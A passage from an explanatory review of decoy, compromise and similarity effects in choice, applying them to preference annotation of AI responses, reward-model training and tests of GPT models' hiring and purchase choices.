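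A wine can be cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines without dominating any one of them. Suppose the target costs £6 and has 3.6 stars, and the other two wines are a £4 bottle with 3.4 stars and a £10 bottle with 3.7. The target beats their average of £7 and 3.55 stars on both price and rating. But the first bottle is cheaper than the target and the second is rated higher, so neither is a decoy. Devine and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also counting how many individual wines each target dominated, and the preference for a target grew with that number.

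More seriously, nobody assigned wines to stores at random. A chain may stock its shops to suit local customers, in which case tastes and choice sets would change together. The method also misses any wine that nobody bought that day, although an unsold wine would be the purest decoy. So the 1-point shift is evidence that choices vary with the set in the predicted direction, but weaker evidence that the dominated wines caused the shift.

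An experiment avoids the first of these problems if the researchers control what customers see. Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues (2022) ran a large field experiment on a flight-comparison website and, as the title of their paper reports, found no evidence of an attraction effect among the recommended flights. Together with the wine data, this suggests that the effect in real purchases is very small or absent. It is far smaller than the 52-point shift in the subscription example.

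### What to expect with long answers

None of these people were comparing long texts, so any prediction about model responses is an inference. The most reasonable prediction is that an ordinary decoy will have little effect. In the parking-fine example, readers have no scores, so they have to notice that response A has a paragraph on late appeals and its decoy doesn't, and then decide that the paragraph matters. Most people couldn't recover the intended scores from a single sentence about orange juice, and judging several dense paragraphs should be harder.

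Some responses differ in ways that are easier to see. If A lists seven numbered steps and the decoy lists only the first five of them, the difference is an amount, like the oil in a bottle, and an attraction effect becomes more plausible. Showing readers a score for each quality should also help, but asking them to produce the scores themselves may not. Frederick and colleagues asked people to do this for gambles, orange juice and televisions, and found an effect only for televisions, where the target's share rose from 34% to 41%.

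Repulsion is also possible. A reader who finds a mistake in one long, formal answer may trust another long, formal answer less, even if it doesn't contain the mistake. This would be more like the uneven logo than the half-empty bottle. An experimenter should therefore allow for a shift in either direction and collect enough judgements to detect a small one. For two options that are initially chosen equally often, a standard calculation gives about 800 judgements per condition for a good chance of detecting a shift of 7 percentage points, and about 39,000 for a shift of 1 point.

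## The compromise effect

In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option to a pair increases the share of the original option that becomes the middle one, relative to the other. The extreme option is the best in the set on one attribute and the worst on another. No option dominates any other, so the effect doesn't depend on people noticing dominance. Many tests of the attraction effect may have failed because people didn't notice the dominance.

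Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the effect before testing it. He reasoned that people who can't decide which attribute matters more look for a choice they can defend, and that a middle option offers some of both attributes. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, participants had described an option in roughly that position as the "safe" or "compromise" choice.

### Measuring the middle option's gain

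In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) showed students catalogue descriptions of Minolta cameras. One group of 106 chose between two models, and another group of 115 could also choose an expensive third model.

| Camera | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| X-370, $170 | 50% | 22% |
| Maxxum 3000i, $240 | 50% | 57% |
| Maxxum 7000i, $470 | – | 21% |

The cheapest camera lost more than half its share when the $470 camera was added, even though the $240 camera was the new one's closest rival.

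To measure the effect, Simonson and Tversky set aside everyone who chose the added option. If M is the middle option, E is the original extreme and N is the new extreme, the effect is

P(M | M, E, N) / [P(M | M, E, N) + P(E | M, E, N)] − P(M | M, E).

For the cameras, this is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.22) − 0.50 = 0.22, a gain of 22 percentage points. Under IIA it would be zero, because the ratio of M to E would stay the same. Simonson and Tversky call the effect compromise only if the middle option gains in both directions, so M must also gain on N when E is added.

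The camera result is strong evidence against IIA (p < 0.01) but weak evidence against regularity, because the $240 camera's share of all choices rose by only 7 points, about one standard error for groups of this size.

In the parking-fine example, response C at (10, 1) could be several times as long as A and quote the regulations in full. A is longer than B, so adding C makes A the medium-length answer. Suppose 40% of readers choose A when only A and B are available, and 20% choose C when it is added.

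| What happens | B (short) | A (medium) | C (very long) | A's share against B | IIA | Regularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 60% | 40% | – | 40% | – | – |
| C draws only on A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 25% | fails | holds |
| C draws proportionally | 48% | 32% | 20% | 40% | holds | holds |
| Weak compromise effect | 42% | 38% | 20% | 47.5% | fails | holds |
| Strong compromise effect | 32% | 48% | 20% | 60% | fails | fails |

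With the weak compromise effect, A and B both lose share, but B loses proportionally more.

Differences in taste would normally work against a compromise effect. If each reader has an ideal length and picks the answer closest to it, C attracts readers who had settled for A but none who wanted a short answer. Simonson and Tversky showed that, under plausible conditions, fixed preferences imply that a new extreme reduces the middle option's share proportionally more than the opposite extreme's. So although a mixture of tastes can violate IIA, it can't easily explain a compromise effect.

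The same test works for other qualities that involve a trade-off. For technical level, an experimenter could compare an explanation for beginners with one for undergraduates, then add one for specialists. For caution, the middle answer to a medical question might give practical advice with warnings. One extreme would only recommend seeing a doctor, and the other would give the advice without warnings.

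### A stable taste for the middle

If most people choose the medium-length answer from a set of three, they may simply prefer that length, and they would then prefer it in pairs too. Suppose the medium answer beats both the short one and the very long one 70% of the time. Under IIA, it would get about 54% of the choices from all three, and the others about 23% each. Of the choices that went to either the medium or the short answer, the medium one would still get 70%, so there would be no compromise effect. To detect the effect, an experimenter therefore needs choices from the pairs as well as from the set of three.

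Another way to separate the two is to make the same option the middle one in some sets and an extreme in others. Simonson did this with calculators, where the ones with more functions were also more likely to need repair. Each column shows the choices of a different group of more than 120 students.

| Calculator | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 functions, 1% repair risk | 5% | – | – |
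| 16 functions, 3% | 48% | 26% | – |
| 24 functions, 5% | 47% | 45% | 36% |
| 32 functions, 7% | – | 29% | 40% |
| 40 functions, 9% | – | – | 24% |

Of the students who chose either the 16-function or the 24-function calculator, 51% chose the 16-function one when it was the middle option, but only 37% did when it was an extreme. Of those who chose either the 24-function or the 32-function calculator, 61% chose the 24-function one when it was the middle option and 47% when it was an extreme. If students had a stable preference for a certain number of functions, these shares would not change with the set. The students also knew that calculators on the market had from 6 to 98 functions, so they could tell how basic each one was without relying on the other options.

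In choices among calculators, mouthwashes, televisions, batteries and apartments, an option's share averaged 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle. Eight of the 11 comparisons were significant at the 5% level and a ninth at the 10% level.

Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute Balance Effects in Choice*, found that people may see an option with equal ratings on both attributes as the compromise even when it isn't in the middle of the set. Annotators who see a response rated 5 for both completeness and readability may therefore prefer it for its balance, and this preference could also appear when they compare only two responses.

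### Why people choose the middle option

Simonson and Tversky explain the effect by extending loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They suggest that people compare each option with the others and give its disadvantages more weight than its advantages. If disadvantages count double, A at (8, 3) and B at (3, 8) tie when they are the only options, because each is 5 points better on one attribute and 5 points worse on the other, for a score of 5 − 10 = −5. Adding C at (10, 1) lowers A's score by only 2, because A differs from C by 2 points on each attribute. B differs from C by 7 points on each, so its score falls by 7. The totals are −7 for A, −9 for C and −12 for B, so the middle option wins and the extreme opposite C does worst, as the cheapest camera did.

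People may dislike extremes on only one attribute. Given a choice between a $40 Emerson cassette player and a $150 Sony, 51% of students chose the Emerson. When a $65 Sony was also available, only 9% chose the Emerson, while 48% chose the $65 Sony and 43% the $150 one. The middle player gained significantly against the cheap one but not against the expensive one. Simonson and Tversky call this pattern polarization, and speculate that people care more about quality because it is the goal of the purchase, while price is only the means. If readers likewise treat completeness as the goal and reading time as the means, adding a medium-length answer could hurt the short answer without hurting the long one.

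Simonson's original explanation, that middle options are easier to justify, has mixed support. He told some students that their class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain them. This made the compromise effect significantly stronger in a pilot study, but in the main experiment it added an average of 2.6 points, which was not significant. When he asked another 100 students how a class would react to each choice, they expected middle options to attract less criticism but not to be easier to justify. Some described people who habitually choose the middle as "wishy washy" or "settling for mediocrity". A wish to avoid criticism therefore fits the results better than ease of justification.

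People don't seem to choose the middle option to avoid thinking. Simonson recorded 21 graduate students thinking aloud as they chose. Of the recordings that ended with a middle option, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% of those that ended with an extreme. Students who chose the middle were also more likely to say the decision was difficult. This suggests that people who have compared the attributes and still can't decide sometimes choose an option because it is in the middle.

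The extreme option can affect choices even when nobody can choose it, as a phantom decoy does. Simonson offered students a battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and another that lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk, and 43% chose the 14-hour battery. When students also saw an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, the 14-hour battery's share rose to 60%. An unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk raised the 12-hour battery's share from 57% to 66%, but that increase was only marginally significant.

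### Why a model of attraction can miss compromise

A model can reproduce the attraction effect without reproducing the compromise effect. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026) prove this in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* for a model that adds up attribute ranks. On each attribute, an option gets one point for itself and one for every option it beats. The model multiplies these points by the chooser's attention to that attribute, then adds the results across attributes. An option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its total.

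Let a be the attention to completeness and b the attention to readability. When only A and B are present, A scores 2a + b and B scores a + 2b. A decoy at (7, 2) is worse than A on both attributes but more complete than B. Adding it raises A's score by a + b, to 3a + 2b, but raises B's by only b, to a + 3b. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the decoy produces an attraction effect by turning B's lead of 2.2 to 2.0 into a lead for A of 3.4 to 3.0.

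Now replace the decoy with the extreme response C at (10, 1). The scores are

- A: 2a + 2b
- B: a + 3b
- C: 3a + b.

A's score is exactly halfway between the other two, so A can never be the most popular choice, whatever the values of a and b. The model uses only ranks, not distances, so A gains nothing from being close to both extremes. Basu Mallik and colleagues point out that producing the compromise effect would require a concave transformation of the ranks, so that moving from last to second place is worth more than moving from second to first. For example, if last, second and first place were worth 1, 2.5 and 3 points, and both attributes got equal attention, A would score 5 and the others 4 each.

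Basu Mallik and colleagues define the compromise effect as the middle option being chosen most often, whereas Simonson and Tversky test whether the middle option gains share relative to each extreme. The model of Basu Mallik and colleagues fails this second test too, because the middle option, A, can never gain against both extremes, B and C. If b is larger than a, adding C raises A's share against B, though always by less than 7 points, but adding B lowers A's share against C. If a is larger than b, the two results are reversed, and if a and b are equal, neither share changes.

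The simple pairwise explanation of attraction also doesn't account for compromise. The target gets an extra win because it beats the decoy, but a middle option that ties with both extremes gets none. Evidence of attraction among model responses would therefore not show that compromise also occurs, so the two effects need separate tests.

### Replications and limits

The published evidence is more consistent for the compromise effect than for attraction. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (Neumann, Böckenholt and Sinha, 2016) combined 142 experimental observations and concluded that people choose middle options significantly more often than others. But the size of the effect varied widely with the design. It was weaker for trade-offs between price and quality, and when researchers compared a pair with a set of three. It was stronger when options differed on more attributes or when the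 attributes weren't numerical.

The result for non-numerical attributes is encouraging for anyone studying model responses, since the attraction effect mostly disappeared without numbers. But those experiments used consumer products, and readers may find it harder to tell which of three long answers is in the middle, except on length, which is easy to see.

Some studies measure the effect by the change in an option's share of all choices, some by the change in its share relative to another option, and some only by how many people choose the middle option. The 2016 analysis found that these measures can lead to contradictory conclusions about what strengthens the effect. Counting only how many people choose the middle option can't distinguish a compromise effect from a stable taste for that option. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect* (Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, 2011),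 an earlier analysis of 83 comparisons, found that the middle option's share of all choices was more likely to rise when researchers compared two sets of three options than when they added a third option to a pair. That makes sense, because the added option takes some choices for itself. Only the comparison with a pair tests regularity, since neither set of three contains the other.

The compromise effect occurs in real purchases as well as hypothetical ones. *Fact or Artifact*, a working paper, reports that it appeared when participants' choices committed them to buying the product. In *Not Just for Consumers*, Trueblood and colleagues (2013) also found it, along with the attraction and similarity effects, in a perceptual task that didn't involve products.

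Larger sets may change which options look extreme. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports that, across nine studies with 9,671 participants in total, people chose more extreme options from larger sets because having several options near the same end made each one seem less extreme. If annotators rank nine responses and three are very long, they may not see any of the three as unusually long.

Annotation forms often allow ties, which could weaken the effect. Suppose 40 of 100 readers firmly prefer A, 40 firmly prefer B and 20 can't decide. If the undecided readers have to choose, they may split evenly between A and B, giving each 50 votes. If adding C makes all 20 choose A as the compromise, A wins 60 to 40. But if they can mark A and B as tied, they may do so with or without C, leaving each with 40 votes. Simonson's recordings make this plausible, because students who chose the middle option often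 found the decision difficult.

Being able to decline doesn't always remove the compromise effect. Lichters, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *How durable are compromise effects?*, found it when people chose among real brands of durable goods, paid real money and had the option of buying nothing. Marking a tie is not quite the same as buying nothing, because a shopper who declines keeps the money, while an annotator who marks a tie is still comparing the responses. Experimenters who allow ties should report how often they occur with and without the extreme response, because leaving ties out could hide a change in who was willing to choose.

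## The similarity effect and near-duplicate responses

In the similarity effect, an added option takes more than its proportional share of choices from the options it resembles. This is the opposite of attraction and compromise, where an added option helps the one it is closest to. If a second long, dense answer to the parking-fine question is as good as response A, it should take some of response A's supporters and none of response B's.

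### Debreu's recordings and the two buses

The best-known example comes from the economist Gerard Debreu, who used it in 1960 to criticise Luce's choice model. In *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006) describe a music lover who is choosing between recordings of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony and Debussy's string quartet, and is more likely to pick the Beethoven. Then a second recording of the symphony is added, by the same orchestra with a different conductor. The Debussy is now the most likely choice, because the two Beethoven recordings split the share that the first one had.

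Suppose the original probabilities were 60% for Beethoven and 40% for Debussy. With a second Beethoven recording, they might be 30% for each Beethoven and 40% for the Debussy. Luce's rule gives the two Beethoven recordings equal strengths, so it predicts 37.5% for each and only 25% for the Debussy.

The example is also a problem for any other model that gives each option one strength, and in which an option does better when it is stronger and worse when its rivals are stronger. The Beethoven beats the Debussy in the pair, so it must be stronger. In the larger set, each Beethoven faces one equal and one weaker rival, while the Debussy faces two stronger ones. Each Beethoven should therefore still be more popular than the Debussy. Debreu's case was a thought experiment, but Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) credit him with anticipating the best-known violation of Luce's model that researchers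 later documented.

Transport researchers use a version with buses. A traveller is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's rule now gives each option a probability of one third, so the second bus cuts driving from 50% to 33%. A more plausible prediction is that the traveller still drives half the time and takes each bus a quarter of the time.

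### Elimination by aspects

Amos Tversky, who later studied the compromise effect with Simonson, proposed a process that gives the more plausible answer. In Tversky's *Elimination by aspects* (1972), an aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, and some aspects matter more than others. The chooser

1. picks one aspect at random from those that some of the options have and others lack, with more important aspects more likely to come up
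2. drops every option that lacks it
3. repeats the process with the remaining options until only one is left.

Suppose the car is convenient, the buses are environmentally friendly, and the traveller cares equally about both qualities. If the traveller considers convenience first, they rule out both buses and drive. If they consider environmental friendliness first, they rule out the car and choose a bus by its colour. Adding the red bus therefore makes the traveller choose the blue bus less often, but not the car.

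For three options, the probability of choosing A is

P(A | A, B, C) = [u(a) + u(ab) × P(A | A, B) + u(ac) × P(A | A, C)] / K.

Here u(a) is the total weight of the aspects that only A has, u(ab) is that of the aspects it shares only with B, and u(ac) is that of the aspects it shares only with C. K is the total weight of all the aspects that could eliminate an option. The three terms cover the three ways A can win. The selected aspect belongs only to A, or A shares it with B and then beats B, or A shares it with C and then beats C.

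Now let C be a response that resembles A. Suppose each response has aspects with a total weight of 1, and B shares no aspects with A or C. When C is absent, A and B split the choices equally. If A and C share aspects with a total weight of s, then K is 3 − s, B's probability is 1/(3 − s), and A and C each have a probability of (1 − s/2)/(3 − s).

| Weight that A and C share | A | C | B | A-to-B ratio |
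|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Half | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| Nine tenths | 26% | 26% | 48% | 0.55 |
| All | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |

When the responses share no aspects, the choice probabilities match Luce's rule. If C is an exact copy of A, no aspect distinguishes the two, so the chooser picks between them at random, and B is still chosen half the time.

Elimination by aspects doesn't describe every kind of choice. According to Exploring Economics, it predicted choices best for gambles and college applicants in Tversky's experiments, but not for a simple task with dots. Rieskamp and colleagues prove that elimination by aspects can't produce the compromise effect. They also prove that a formal version of the loss-aversion explanation of compromise can't produce the similarity effect.

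In the similarity effect, adding a copy of A hurts A, but loss aversion predicts that it should help A, as the simple scoring rule from the compromise example shows. With disadvantages counting double, A and B tie at −5 when they are the only options. Adding an exact copy of A leaves A's score unchanged, since A has no disadvantages compared with its copy. But B now has disadvantages compared with both, so its score falls to −10.

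### Why sampled responses are often alike

Developers often collect several responses by running one model repeatedly on the same prompt. In each run, the model draws one word or word fragment at a time, starting from the same probability distribution. If a particular opening, structure or conclusion is highly probable, many of the responses will share it. Short factual answers leave especially little room for variation. In the Oppenheimer experiment by Xu and colleagues, a typical GPT-3.5 answer was a single sentence saying that Oppenheimer did not win the Nobel Prize, and other samples could do little more than reword it.

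Similar responses accumulate quickly. If a model writes a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, a developer who draws four responses will get 3.2 long ones on average.

| Long answers | Short answers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 41% |
| 3 | 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 2 | 15% |
| 1 | 3 | 3% |
| 0 | 4 | under 1% |

Among the sets that contain both kinds, about 70% have three long answers and one short one. The rate of near-duplicates in a real dataset will depend on the prompts, how much randomness the developer allows, and whether the responses come from more than one model.

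Two long answers can also differ enough in quality to affect readers' choices. If readers notice that C leaves out something A includes, C is a decoy and may help A. If they don't notice or don't care, C is a near-duplicate and takes some of A's first choices. The same pair could therefore have opposite effects on careful and hurried readers.

### Stable tastes in pooled data

Elimination by aspects describes a person whose attention moves between aspects. A group can produce the same shares even if each member's attention stays on one aspect, as with the dog lovers and cat lovers. Rieskamp and colleagues give the example of a luxurious, expensive car and a basic, cheap one that each have half the market. A second cheap car appeals only to buyers who care mainly about price, so the luxurious car keeps its half and the cheap cars share the other half.

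No buyer has changed their mind about how the original two cars compare. A similarity effect in a dataset from many annotators is therefore weak evidence that the set of responses influenced anyone's judgement.

Repeated choices by the same people can help separate the two explanations. A buyer with a stable taste always picks the same car from the original pair, while a buyer whose attention shifts switches between the two. In an experiment that Rieskamp and colleagues describe, 53 people chose between the same 100 pairs of gambles in each of five sessions. On average, they changed 11% of their choices between the first two sessions, and nobody was consistent across both. Some of those changes may reflect indifference, because participants had to pick one gamble from each pair.

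The same caution applies to LLM judges. If a developer pools verdicts from several judges, or from one judge whose answers vary between runs, a similarity effect could come entirely from differences between those judges or runs.

### First choices and full rankings

Stable tastes affect first choices and full rankings differently. Suppose each judge has a fixed utility U for every response, meaning a value that doesn't depend on which other responses are in the set, and ranks responses from the highest utility to the lowest. The judge puts A above B whenever U(A) is greater than U(B). No other response appears in that comparison, so for every set S that contains A and B,

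P(A above B in S) = P(U(A) > U(B)).

This holds however much the judges differ from one another. It also holds if a judge's utilities vary from day to day, as long as the variation doesn't depend on the set.

To be someone's first choice, however, A has to beat every other response:

P(A first in S) = P(U(A) > U(j) for every other response j in S).

This probability depends on who likes the added response, C. If C appeals mainly to people who also like A, it takes first places from A but few from B.

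Suppose 100 readers rank responses A, B and C, where C is a near copy of A. Half want a complete answer and half want a readable one, and nobody has a consistent preference between A and C.

| Readers | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | A | C | B |
| 25 | C | A | B |
| 25 | B | A | C |
| 25 | B | C | A |

B gets 50 first places and A gets 25, but 50 readers still rank A above B, as they would if C were absent. This matters when a developer turns the judgements into pairs for training.

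| What the readers did | A beats B | B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| Compared only A and B | 50 | 50 |
| Ranked A, B and C | 50 | 50 |
| Chose the best of A, B and C | 25 | 50 |

The last row has only 75 comparisons of A and B because the 25 readers who chose C didn't reveal which of the other two they preferred. All 25 preferred A to B, so leaving them out makes B look twice as strong as A. Near-duplicates can therefore distort data from best-of-K choices, even though full rankings would give the right answer.

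*Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) calls rankings context-independent if ranking a smaller set directly gives the same distribution of orders as ranking everything and then deleting the other items. Plackett–Luce satisfies this condition, as do many models that violate IIA. Fixed utilities always satisfy it, because deleting C from a reader's list leaves A and B in the same order.

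Attraction and compromise change both first choices and full rankings when they alter how people compare A and B. If a decoy persuades 10 of 100 readers to prefer A to B, those 10 will rank A above B and may also make A their first choice. A change in the order of A and B across full rankings is therefore better evidence that the other responses influenced readers than a change in first choices. Finding no change is less informative, because some readers' shifts toward A may have cancelled out others' shifts toward B.

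Near-duplicates can still affect pairwise orders if judges' utilities change during a ranking. Suppose a reader uses elimination by aspects to choose first place, then draws a new random aspect to choose second place. If the set contains A, B and C, an exact copy of A, the reader puts B first half the time and A and C first a quarter of the time each. After putting C first, the reader is equally likely to put A or B second, so A ranks above B only 37.5% of the time, down from 50% in the pair. Someone with a stable preference for complete answers would always put A second after choosing C.

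Judges who can't compare some of the responses can cause a similar problem. Li and colleagues describe a model in which a judge is sure about the order of some items but has no view on how another item compares with them, and so places it at random. Suppose a reader knows that A is better than two shortened versions of it but can't compare any of the three with B. Given only A and B, the reader puts B first half the time. Given all four responses, the reader is equally likely to put B in any of four positions, only one of which is above A, so B's chance of beating A falls from 50% to 25%. This looks like an attraction effect, although the shortened versions haven't made A more appealing. Experimenters could measure how often this happens by letting readers mark responses as impossible to compare.

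### When near-duplicates reverse a majority preference

In the Oppenheimer experiment, a reward model learned to prefer the less popular answer. Xu and colleagues also work out when such a reversal happens. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and all are indifferent between answers of the kind they prefer. Each set contains two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. Annotators then choose each of the majority's answers 30% of the time and the minority's answer 40% of the time, the same shares as in the Beethoven example.

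A reward model fitted to these choices gives the minority's answer the higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If each set had contained one answer of each kind, the majority's answer would have had the higher reward, by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. Annotators have the same preferences in both cases, and only the number of similar answers differs.

A reversal occurs when the majority's kind makes up a larger share of the answers shown than of the answers chosen. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer that kind, q the share of the model's responses that are of that kind, and K the number of responses in a set. Sets with only one kind carry no information about which kind people prefer. In the other sets, the majority's kind makes up an average share of

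F = (q − q^K) / (1 − q^K − (1 − q)^K).

Xu and colleagues prove that if K is at least 3 and p is less than F, the reward model favours the minority's kind of answer. With enough data, the tuned language model then produces that kind almost every time. The proof assumes that the reward model learns one score for each kind. The following values are for a language model that produces the majority's kind 80% of the time.

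| Responses per set | Majority needed to avoid a reversal |
|---|---|
| 2 | more than 50% |
| 3 | more than 60% |
| 4 | more than 66% |
| 9 | more than 77% |

A 60% majority is therefore enough when annotators compare pairs, but not when they choose the best of four. The threshold also rises with q, so a model that already tends to write what most people want is more likely to learn the opposite. Direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model, fails under the same condition.

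Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice into several pairs might help. It doesn't help in the example with 60% and 40%, for the same reason as with the Oppenheimer answers. In every 100 choices, the minority's answer wins 80 pairs against the majority's kind of answer and loses 60.

Near-duplicates can cause trouble even when annotators compare only two responses at a time. In inclusive learning, a method meant to reflect the range of people's preferences, the language model's probability of writing a response serves as the reward. If annotators prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, the method trains the model to make each short answer 1.5 times as likely as each long one. If there are 10 ways to write the short answer and 100 ways to write the long one, the total weights are 15 and 100, so the model gives a short answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues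 conclude that inclusive learning would favour long answers, since there are usually more ways to phrase them. They demonstrated the mechanism in simulations with artificial messages but didn't test whether it makes real language models write longer answers.

They also state that human preferences for text violate IIA. They base this on constructed cases, such as the choice between "dog", "cat" and "feline", and on the observation that any message has others that mean almost the same thing. The Oppenheimer experiment can't support the claim either, because they wrote two fixed tastes into the instructions for their simulated annotators. The researchers say other prompts gave similar results, but they report only one.

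The argument is convincing for exact paraphrases. Suppose someone chooses a concise answer over an informative one 40% of the time. If we add two rewordings of the informative answer, IIA requires the concise answer's share to fall to 2/11, or 18% (the paper mistakenly gives 2/3). Someone who doesn't care about the wording would still choose the concise answer 40% of the time. It is much less clear how often annotators treat two sampled answers as interchangeable. An experimenter could measure this by adding a near copy of one answer to a fixed pair.

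## Language models choosing among options described by attributes

Researchers have tested language models much as Huber and colleagues tested students, by asking them to choose between two products or job candidates and then adding a worse one. Early tests found an attraction effect in GPT-4 and mixed results in other models. A later test with newly written product descriptions found the effect in people, but not in language models prompted to answer as those people would. The early results are mostly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old.

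### Products with and without a decoy

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested whether training a model to follow instructions makes its choices more like people's. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned on instructions and, in some cases, with RLHF. The models chose among frying pans, phones, cars and properties, each with a price and a quality rating. The study used 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 that added a decoy, covering every order of the options.

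A model's score is the target's share of choices when the decoy is present minus its share when the decoy is absent. A positive score therefore means the attraction effect is strong enough to violate regularity.

| Model | Training | Expensive target | Cheap target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and RLHF | −0.02 | 0.08 |
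| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4 | Includes RLHF | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies the decoy effect. Their results only partly support this, since five of the ten scores for tuned models are negative. The evidence was more consistent for the two other biases they tested, a preference for guaranteed gains over risky ones and a tendency to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

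DaVinci's scores are negative because it almost always chose the last option. A model that always does this picks the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option ones, for a score of 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17. Random guessing gives the same score. If tuning only taught a model to read the options and stop choosing decoys, its score could rise from −0.17 to 0 without any attraction effect. That may account for much of the difference between DaVinci and DaVinci-003.

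Flan-T5 chose the expensive product nearly 100% of the time when there were two options, so a decoy could hardly raise that product's share. When the decoy cost even more, the model sometimes chose it instead.

GPT-4's score of 0.38 for expensive targets was the largest in the study, while its score of 0.05 for cheap ones was not statistically significant. Because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, the researchers first showed it an unrelated example, such as a choice between a white shirt and a black one. But Mistral-Instruct's decoy scores fell steadily as the researchers added more of these examples.

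A later study also complicates the claim about tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tuned two base models on each other's instruction data and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. The researchers reused the certainty and belief tests from the earlier study but not the decoy test, so it remains unclear how tuning affects attraction.

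### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a fair and experienced recruiter. They told the models that each job required two equally important qualifications. These were the candidates for a nursing job.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
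| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The prompts for welders, house cleaners and software developers used the same numbers. For mechanical engineers and social psychologists, one qualification was a degree and the other was years of experience. The model had to reply with a single letter. For GPT-3.5, the researchers averaged the probability of each letter over all six orders of the candidates. Probabilities were not available for GPT-4, so the researchers collected 100 answers for each order.

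With GPT-3.5, adding the decoy raised the target's probability for all six jobs. With GPT-4, the average increase was larger, but it was significant for only five jobs. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, for which the target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years. When Valkanova and Yordanov changed the decoy's degree to a PhD, the target's share rose significantly.

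They found this by trying every combination of qualifications for the decoy, which is weaker evidence than predicting in advance which one would work. But across all the combinations, the target gained when only it dominated the third candidate, lost when only the competitor did, and changed little when both did. A general shift toward one qualification whenever a third candidate appears can't explain this pattern.

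When both qualifications were measured in years, decoys helped the target most if they were worse than it on both. In the 1982 experiment with students, however, such decoys helped less than those that were worse only on the target's weak attribute. When one qualification was a degree, decoys helped most if they had the same degree as the target. Phantom candidates, who were better than the target but had no work permit, also helped the target, though less consistently.

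GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect, while GPT-3.5 showed fewer. Adding a candidate with 1 year of the first qualification and 8 of the second made the target the middle option and raised its share. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, the target's share fell markedly. This is weak evidence of a compromise effect, because independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) also predicts that the target loses some share when a good third candidate joins.

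Valkanova and Yordanov varied the candidates' gender by writing "his" or "her" in place of "their". With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target only when the two had the same gender. In two jobs, a male decoy reduced a female target's chances. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average. In half the jobs it didn't matter, and in the other half a decoy helped more if its gender matched both the target's gender and the occupation's dominant gender.

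Valkanova and Yordanov tested a warning that explained the decoy effect, gave an example, and advised the model to compare candidates in pairs and ignore dominated ones. It did not significantly change either model's average bias. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists but slightly increased it for the other jobs. However, a comparison across six jobs could easily miss a moderate benefit. The prompt also asked for only a letter, so the model could not write out the recommended pairwise comparisons. Valkanova and Yordanov did not test step-by-step reasoning. They tried four descriptions of the recruiter's role, which made no significant difference.

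Dominated candidates could appear in real hiring systems by accident, for instance when a database holds both an old and a current CV for the same person. An applicant could also submit a second, worse CV on purpose.

### All four effects in GPT models

In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects and reported finding all four. Attraction and repulsion are opposites, so they presumably depended on where the added option was placed. The models remained sensitive to the other options when they had to make suggestions or list pros and cons instead of choosing.

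The study appeared as a one-page conference abstract that gives no model versions, trial counts or effect sizes. It says that the effects differed in some ways from those in people, but doesn't say how. The study is a reason to test for all four effects, but it gives little basis for predicting their size.

### People and their digital twins

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) directly compared people with their "digital twins", language models prompted with one person's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, abilities and economic preferences. The test of context effects involved 501 people and their twins. Each person and twin made three hypothetical purchases, one from two options, one with a decoy and one with an extreme option. The products were printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality.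 The researchers wrote all the options for the study, so none could have been in the model's training data.

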